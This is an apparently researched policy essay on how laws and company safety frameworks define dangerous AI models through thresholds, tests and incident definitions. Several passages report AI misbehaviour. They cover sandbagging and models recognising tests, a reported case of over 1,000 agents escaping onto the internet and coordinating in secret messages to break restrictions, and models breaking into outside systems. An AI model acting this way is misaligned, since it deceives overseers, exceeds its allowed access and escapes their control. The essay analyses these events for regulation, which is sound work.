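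The Federation proposes sending models to federally funded research centers, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for independent assessment. These centers already have staff who work on classified projects, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would add time and cost, but considers both manageable because the centers already have the contracts and secure facilities.

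This would probably catch technical errors. It would do less to check political pressure, because the centers depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A developer would also need a way to challenge a decision. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to argue that its model had been wrongly designated.

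### How much of a test should be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer who has them can train a model to answer them, or to fail them, without changing its ability at anything else. Questions from a hacking test could also give attackers useful methods or reveal which government defences are weak. Publishing the exact threshold might show a foreign intelligence service what the NSA considers dangerous.

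Secrecy makes it hard for developers to tell whether the rule covers their models. A start-up that has just finished Model D, for example, can't compare its own test results with the threshold, so it doesn't know whether to plan for a 30-day delay. It can ask the government, but it has to explain an unfinished product to officials and wait for their answer. If the model is covered, the start-up may not learn which ability caused this or what it could change.

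A large company that has seen the framework has an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Leaving them out also weakens the rule, because they can't recall a dangerous model once they have released its parameters, and they are among the developers the government most needs to reach. Taylor (2026), who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable.

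The government could release the rules for running the test, a description of the abilities it measures and some retired questions, while keeping the live questions secret, as many examination boards do. A private practice test would let developers estimate their scores. None of this would reveal much to an attacker. As long as the framework remains voluntary, the present secrecy is mainly unfair to smaller developers.

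### A public benchmark in a company policy

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, used a test score as its threshold in its *AGI Readiness Policy* of July 2024. Once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of competitive programming problems, Magic would introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before substantial further development or public release. The best public model at the time scored just under 49%, so the threshold was meant to mark the point where Magic might be advancing the state of the art.

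The threshold did not mark that point for long. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that scored about 66%. A Magic model scoring 51% would then have been well behind the frontier, but the policy would still have required the tests.

Magic's threshold was clear and easy to check, and it was more likely to cause too much testing than too little. But skill at programming contests is only loosely related to the dangers the policy covered, so a model could score 30% and still help with a biological weapon.

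xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 used a public benchmark closer to the problem. MASK puts models under pressure to state things they do not believe, and xAI made a dishonesty rate below one in two a condition of deployment. The benchmark was relevant, but the threshold was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed.

### How test scores go wrong

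A benchmark becomes saturated when most new models score near the top. GPT-4 scored so high on MMLU in 2023 that the benchmark had little room left to distinguish later models. A definition meant to pick out the most capable systems stops working once its benchmark is saturated, but saturation is not necessarily a fault in a hazard test. If every new model can really help an amateur make a nerve agent, all of them should score high on a test for that hazard. The test is at fault only if its tasks are much easier than the real attack.

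Leaked questions make scores misleadingly high. Public benchmarks end up on websites, developers collect those websites as training data, and the model may memorise the answers. A tester can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model scores 90% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, the old ones were probably in its training data. A leak makes a rule over-inclusive, because the rule then covers models that have memorised answers but can't do the work. A leak also gives developers a reason to dispute any high score.

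Testers who make too little effort can miss a model's dangerous abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on an AI forum, inferred that the UK's AI Security Institute had only shallow access to that model before its release. It warned that users, with much more time and better techniques, might later bring out dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A law that uses test scores should therefore set a minimum level of access and effort, and require new tests when someone discovers a better technique.

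The most difficult failure is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, cite evidence that models have sometimes done this. They build their theory on the premise that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. If the questions haven't leaked, a high score is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

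This is likely to get worse as models improve. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, and current auditing methods to become less reliable. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) similarly argues that benchmarks don't capture how models "perform for the test", and recommends that governments rely more on inquiry.

A drafter can allow for this by treating high and low scores differently. A score above the threshold could bring a model within the law immediately. A score below it would exempt the model only if the tester had also tried to reveal hidden ability through further training, checked for signs that the model recognised the test, and compared the result with what models of similar general ability can do. If a model writes excellent software but cannot find a simple flaw in someone else's, the tester should doubt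 the low score.

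## Writing hazard thresholds in company safety frameworks

A test score is useful only if someone has decided which danger it indicates and what should happen when a model reaches that score. AI companies make these decisions in their safety frameworks, the first of which appeared before any law required one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

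Most frameworks set thresholds by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents this as a compromise between a compute threshold and a direct limit on risk. A direct limit requires a reliable estimate of how likely a disaster is. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable record.

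### From a biological hazard to a threshold

Nobody can tell whether a model has reached a threshold that only names a hazard, such as "biological weapons." A company also has to choose a threat scenario, the ability that would make the scenario likely, a test for that ability, a person to judge the results, and a safeguard. The lower of the two chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows what each choice involves.

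The scenario specifies the attacker as a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it. The higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs.

The relevant ability is whatever this attacker lacks. A novice may be able to find a published method but not know why an experiment failed, so skill at diagnosing failed experiments could matter more than knowledge of the method. Anthropic's policy refers to a model that can "significantly help" such people, but gives no figure for how much help is significant. Most people would call a rise in a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 significant, but probably not a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900.

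A company can test a model with written questions, then with harder problems in laboratory troubleshooting, then with a trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model. Each test is closer to the scenario than the one before and costs more. Anthropic's policy doesn't name a test or a pass mark. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying its tests in advance. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

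Anthropic's specialists draft a report on the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose the same risks anyway.

The safeguards for this threshold include filters that screen conversations for weapons work, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's parameters. These safeguards fit the scenario, since a novice is unlikely to defeat a good filter or break into a data center. A state weapons program might do both. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security for the higher threshold.

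Model C, the hypothetical chatbot that can coach an amateur through making a nerve agent, would cross the lower threshold however much compute it used. But the threshold works only if all five choices are sound. A company could run a well-run trial with biology graduates and still learn little about the danger from Model C, which is chemical.

### Three current frameworks

The table gives the thresholds in the Anthropic policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three, but the company was still using it to classify a new model in September 2026. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives an attacker.

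| Hazard | Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, lower level | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | High: gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Tracked level: gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift", with a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" |
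| Biological and chemical, higher level | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to new weapons with catastrophic potential | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a threat without human help | Critical level: gives the same actors uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyber | None | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical level: gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
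| AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Acceleration: "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Automation: can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at similar cost |

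Google's biological levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

Companies use the same labels for different levels of hazard. Google's "critical" biological level concerns attackers with low to medium resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. A journalist comparing two companies' models by whether they had reached a "critical" level could easily misjudge which was more dangerous.

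The three companies also measure added danger from different starting points. OpenAI measures its High biological level against the tools available in 2021, Google measures its misuse levels against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic measures its higher threshold against access to only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because last year's model was already dangerous. But a later baseline excludes more danger, because any help that was already available by that date doesn't count as added.

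Much of the wording is vague. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises concerns about the thresholds for cyber ability in particular. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that one of the frameworks it examined did not clearly link its indicators of danger to any specific test or number.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" suggests a calculation. Suppose 20 people attempt an attack over ten years, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 50,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 200, the expected toll rises by 4,000, to 5,000. An assessor who expected only two attempts would estimate 400 additional deaths. Nobody knows how many people will try, and the framework doesn't specify whether 400 or 4,000 additional deaths counts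 as severe.

Google says the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its judgements will often be partly subjective. Anthropic similarly says it can't yet specify in detail beforehand which tests will be decisive, and hopes its recommendations will become more specific. Wording this imprecise is reasonable in a document that guides a company's own staff, but it would be a poor basis for a fine, because a company could interpret it in its own favour without being dishonest or clearly wrong.

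### Meta's outcome-based approach

Meta's February 2025 framework, one of twelve covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, starts with disastrous outcomes rather than the model's abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company lists outcomes it considers intolerable and writes scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause them. It then tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios.

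Suppose the outcome is a mass poisoning, and in the scenario an amateur obtains the ingredients for a nerve agent, makes it and spreads it through a building. Model C can explain how to make the agent, which is enough to require safeguards under a capability threshold. Under the outcome-based approach, the company also has to ask whether the amateur could manage the other steps. If the amateur couldn't get the ingredients and Model C were no help with the other steps, the model would not enable the scenario.

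Defining a threshold by an attack scenario ties it more closely to actual harm and makes a company less likely to restrict chemistry useful to students and manufacturers. The Frontier Model Forum considers this approach a promising compromise between compute and risk thresholds. But the company has to judge every step of an attack, including those that don't involve AI, and an attacker may find a route that the scenario doesn't cover.

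The word "uniquely" also causes a problem when two companies have equally dangerous chatbots. Each company can correctly argue that its own chatbot enables nothing an attacker couldn't do with the other, so both stay on sale without safeguards.

### Compute and general ability as reasons to test

These hazard-based frameworks still use intrinsic tests, mainly to decide when to check for hazards again. The best-known example is Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, so a developer that doubles its compute and makes training twice as efficient has increased its effective compute fourfold.

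That trigger appears only in the current policy's change log. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

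The comparison with earlier models is still intrinsic, but it no longer has a numerical threshold. Somebody now has to decide whether an improvement is significant, whereas previously an employee could calculate when the next assessment was due. That calculation was never easy, though, because effective compute depends on how much compute a new method saves.

Anthropic also gave up a related safety margin. Its first policy called for tests that would give warning before a model reached a threshold, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its methods. The company relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal.

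Google keeps more of the intrinsic approach. After training a model further, it looks at the model's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores to help decide whether the new version needs another full assessment for dangerous abilities. This resembles Heim and Koessler's two-stage scheme, except that the company runs both stages. It avoids weeks of specialist testing after every small change. But a model could learn one harmful skill while its general scores hardly change, as Model D, the small hacking assistant, might have done. Google can reduce that risk by also running lighter versions of its hazard tests, but the framework does not require them every time.

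OpenAI has begun to use general ability as a trigger for monitoring. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company now monitors all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which uses about 20% more compute. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face that summer, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A general ability trigger is useful here because no one has to predict the particular hazard.

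### Measuring what a model adds

The most direct way to test the lower biological thresholds is to give novices laboratory work and see whether a model helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory that together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

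Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this could also have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

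That range includes both a model that lowers a novice's chances of success and one that more than doubles them. The trial was too small to distinguish between the two on the full set of tasks. If 5% of novices succeed unaided and a model doubles this to 10%, researchers need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each. Detecting the rise in the earlier example, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, would require about 2,900 in each group.

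The models also dated from mid-2025, and far more capable ones had replaced them by the end of 2026. Novices who work with AI every day may get more out of it than the participants did. And the tasks left out other parts of an attack, such as choosing a pathogen and spreading it.

The trial is still good evidence against the simplest fear, that any chatbot good at biology exams will turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show that a model is below a threshold phrased as "significantly help". Companies had not waited for such evidence. In June 2025, the month the trial began, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing because its models were approaching its High level for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

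### The judgements of 2026

In its September 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower chemical and biological threshold. This is a weaker claim than showing that the model can help a novice build a weapon, so the company can apply the safeguards without the very large trial that proof might require. If the model is actually below the threshold, the filters will mostly affect legitimate biologists by blocking their requests.

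In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The higher threshold is harder to test for than the lower one. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. No company can run a realistic experiment in which a team designs and releases a new pathogen, so it has to infer the answer from separate pieces of the work.

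OpenAI faced the same difficulty with hacking. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical cyber level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

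For more than three weeks, OpenAI applied precautions without knowing whether the threshold required them. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, and it turned out to be justified. But a rule that covers every model whose danger nobody can exclude will cover more models as they improve, because almost any hazard is harder to exclude in a strong general model. Such a rule also gives companies a reason to test too little, since a careful developer may find signs of danger that a careless one misses, and would then be the only one that has to slow down.

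Thresholds for AI research have been the hardest to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

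An outside reviewer, METR (2026), was also dissatisfied with the evidence in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticized a staff survey on how much the model helped for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted its own earlier finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring.

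A weak argument that a model is below a threshold does not show that the model is above it. But if the company has the burden of proof, a weak argument should count as a failure. Anthropic's October 2024 policy implied that the company had this burden, since it required an affirmative case that models were far enough from the thresholds.

### How Anthropic rewrote its research threshold

Anthropic replaced its whole policy two weeks after acknowledging that it was hard to rule out that a model had crossed the old threshold. It then reworded the new research threshold in April 2026 and again in July.

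In April, Anthropic clarified that the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities has to double. Readers could have taken the February wording to mean the productivity of researchers. In the current policy's example, compute and efficiency each normally increase threefold a year, so effective compute increases ninefold. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase.

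This standard is hard to meet if AI speeds up only the research and not the supply of chips. With compute still growing threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in a year for effective compute to grow 81-fold. That is three years of normal efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one. If AI only doubled the pace of those gains, efficiency would improve ninefold and effective compute would grow 27-fold, leaving Anthropic below the threshold.

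The distinction matters because researchers may already be much more productive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, that increase would not by itself meet the threshold as worded since April.

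The July change addressed the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year, and then the easy discoveries run out. Without AI tools, the index would now rise by only 4 points a year, but with them it still rises by 10, so AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under the July wording, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold, because the overall rate has not increased.

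Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress in this case would be more likely to continue at the same pace than to accelerate. That reason is coherent, and a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers some of the danger from models that do much of a company's research. But Anthropic narrowed the definition when it was finding it hard to show that its models were below the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient result. One remedy would be to require a company that changes a threshold to judge its current models under both the old and new wording and publish both results.

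Anthropic also changed what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the strictest measures have been recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily have got the impression that the commitments were binding.

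Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay development. If it has crossed the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in the more likely situation where several companies are at a similar level and at least one is careless.

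The other two companies have also kept some flexibility. On 18 August, less than two weeks after Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Its reason, Constantin reports, is that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. In this case the company applied the existing threshold to Astra before replacing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out the year before that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities, so some rewriting was overdue.

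Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to give warning before a model reaches them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may raise the threshold if the model's abilities are still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. A threshold that triggers alerts too early does need adjusting, but the company that can raise it also employs the staff who would have to respond to the alerts.

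### The company as judge

All three companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic names the officials responsible, while Google's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function." At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it wrongly concludes that a model has not, it is not required to obtain the review that might have exposed the error.

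A change in April 2026 partly fixed this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review at any time and approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything the company has removed from the public version. Anthropic also shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. These are real checks, but an employee who disagrees with the chief executive's reading of "significantly" might have no violation to report.

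On 16 November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would place assessors inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This will give outsiders much better evidence about whether the protections work, but OpenAI will still decide which level a model has reached.

When Google considers whether the remaining risk from a dangerous model is acceptable, it can also take into account that another company already offers a similar model with weaker protections. The resulting estimate of how much harm one more model would do may be correct, but this approach has the same defect as the word "uniquely" in Meta's framework. Anthropic's policy handles this better because it requires the company to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even where its own contribution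 is small.

### Hazards missing from the list

A model can be dangerous in a way that a framework's thresholds don't cover. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so Model D would not cross any of its thresholds, although OpenAI's and Google's frameworks cover cyberattacks. Anthropic says that its policy focuses on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, and that its usage rules and other documents deal with the rest. Under California's law, some autonomous cyberattacks are catastrophic risks, and Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

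A company can remove a hazard from its safety framework and address it through other policies, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the argument unconvincing. He accepts that society as a whole can best deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thinks this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

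Five months later Google moved in the opposite direction when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google still calls this level exploratory. OpenAI leaves harmful manipulation out of the document in which it sets its own thresholds, but deals with it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain to regulators how it meets its legal obligations.

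A longer list would help with hazards that some companies already recognise, but not with those that none has thought of. OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for a second group of subjects, including long-range autonomy, self-replication and nuclear weapons. Google says it continues to look for new areas of severe risk. Neither arrangement requires the company to hold back a model because of a danger it has not yet written a threshold for.

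## Defining systems by behaviour

Most hazards in company frameworks start with a person who wants to do harm and could use a model's help. A model's own behaviour can also be dangerous, for example if it deceives its developer, evades monitoring or resists shutdown. A rule about such behaviour can refer to an ability, a tendency or an event. For example, a hypothetical Model H that does programming work inside a company may have the ability to switch off the software that monitors it. Trying to do so in 30 of 1,000 tests would show a tendency, and doing so on the company's servers on 4 May would be an event.

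Models with the same ability can differ in how often they use it. Nearly every chatbot can lie, but some lie much more often than others. An event proves that a model can do something but may reveal little about how often it tends to, because even very rare behaviour will occur with enough use. A model that misbehaves once in a million tasks will do so about ten times a day at a company that gives it ten million tasks a day.

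### Events: the critical safety incident

The US frontier laws use events to decide what developers must report. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
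- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. The fourth covers deception even if no one is harmed, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without that exclusion, developers would have to report their own tests that elicited deception.

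New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft Great American AI Act differed from all three state laws in that its definition did not require actual harm and did not include deception of the developer. New York's original act, before the 2026 amendments, did not require actual harm either. It covered events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

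| Event | State laws | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's parameters, and nobody has been hurt yet | No | Probably |
| A model escapes control and injures one person | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes control openly and injures nobody | No | Probably |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors but does not escape | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not |

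An incident at OpenAI shows why these differences matter. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents had got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

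If nobody was hurt, only the deception clause could make this a critical safety incident under the state laws. The company could argue that the agents were communicating with each other and not deceiving anyone. If the agents were in an evaluation, the exclusion would apply only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception, so a test of hacking or programming would probably not qualify. The clause also requires the agents' behaviour to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A thousand agents cooperating to evade their restrictions seems good evidence of that, but the developer makes the first judgement. If, as Pho reported, SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack that summer, at least one of the clause's conditions was not met.

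Most of these arguments would not have arisen under the federal draft, because the incident would probably have counted as a loss of control whether or not the agents had deceived anyone.

Anthropic's incidents fit the state definitions even less well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. Without deception or injury, none of the four would be a critical safety incident under the state laws, so a developer would not have to report them. The laws do require a report when a model secretly subverts its monitoring, if the risk is great enough.

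Even a well-drafted event definition works only if the developer notices the event. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer takes two weeks to notice an incident and then uses the full 15 days, the state learns about it 29 days after it began. The 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois would reduce this to 17 days. A company with poor monitoring detects and reports fewer incidents, which makes it look safer than a careful competitor.

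Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents under the state laws, so a company that finds an AI agent in its systems doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it. But outsiders can't see what happens inside a laboratory, so a reporting rule also needs a separate duty to monitor internal models and keep the records. Without that duty, some developers may have few incidents to report because they do little monitoring.

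The injury requirement is hard to justify for a reporting duty, because an unnecessary report does little harm. A better definition would combine the state laws' deception clause with the federal draft's approach to harm, and also cover any unauthorised entry into an outside system. Regulators would receive more trivial reports, but they could discard them.

### Abilities: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

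A law meant to prevent a disaster has to apply before one happens. The most ambitious ability-based definition in US legislation is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It has not become law, and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

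The bill defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The general definition is intrinsic and covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance over "a broad range of domains or tasks". The other is problem-relative and covers systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

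The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that the introduced text defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and use only inside a company counts as deployment. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

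A separate provision would pause work on advanced AI, defined by compute as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But nothing in these accounts limits the permanent precursor ban to large models, so it could cover models too small for the temporary pause.

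### How the summary differs from the bill

Under the bill's introduced text, as Reason quotes it, a system with a listed trait is illegal. Someone who read only the sponsors' summary could badly misjudge what the bill prohibits. The summary describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence but doesn't mention a ban on precursors. It mentions "dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands, only to say that the new department would monitor them and supervise their removal. Stan similarly describes the section-by-section summary as treating a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

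A ban worded "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" rather than "develop or deploy" could also cover an investor in an AI company, or a student who downloads a model with a banned trait.

Accounts of the general definition vary too. The summary uses "match or exceed" over a broad range of tasks, whereas Stan describes a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks, and Fortune describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability. Suppose a model does at least as well as a typical professional at 70 of 100 kinds of office work, but does better at only 40 of those 70. It matches or exceeds humans over a broad range of tasks but doesn't beat them at most, so the summary's wording would probably make it illegal and Stan's would not.

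None of these versions specifies which humans to use for comparison. A model might write better legal contracts than an average adult, about as well as an average lawyer, and worse than a leading specialist. A court would need to choose one of these standards before it could decide whether the model exceeded human performance.

### "Can easily be modified"

The general definition also covers a system that someone "can easily" modify to exhibit human-level abilities. Executive Order 14110 had a similar clause. Without such a clause, a developer could release a model that falls just short of the definition and leave customers to make the final changes, such as connecting it to tools or training it a little more.

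A model can come to meet this definition without changing, because new research can make it easier to modify. For example, reasoning training probably turned GPT-4o into the much stronger o1 for relatively little extra compute. Before anyone had discovered how to do this, GPT-4o would not have seemed easy to modify in that way. Once a laboratory publishes such a method, every suitable model already in circulation might meet the definition. Under a ban on possession, people who already had one of these models could become offenders because of research they didn't know about.

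A drafter could reduce the problem by stating a budget and a date. For example, the clause might cover a model that a skilled team could bring above the threshold for less than $1 million, using methods publicly known when the developer released it. Developers could then test whether a model is covered. The rule would miss methods discovered after release, so a regulator would need a separate power to restrict a model later.

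### Testing the bill against current models

By the end of 2026, several leading models would probably be illegal under the precursor list. The table compares five of the traits with the evidence.

| Banned trait | Evidence about leading models | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | AI agents do a growing share of research work, and METR attributes most of a recent acceleration to them | Probably |
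| Helping to design weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower chemical and biological threshold | Probably, though Anthropic's decision was partly a precaution |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical cyber level | Yes |
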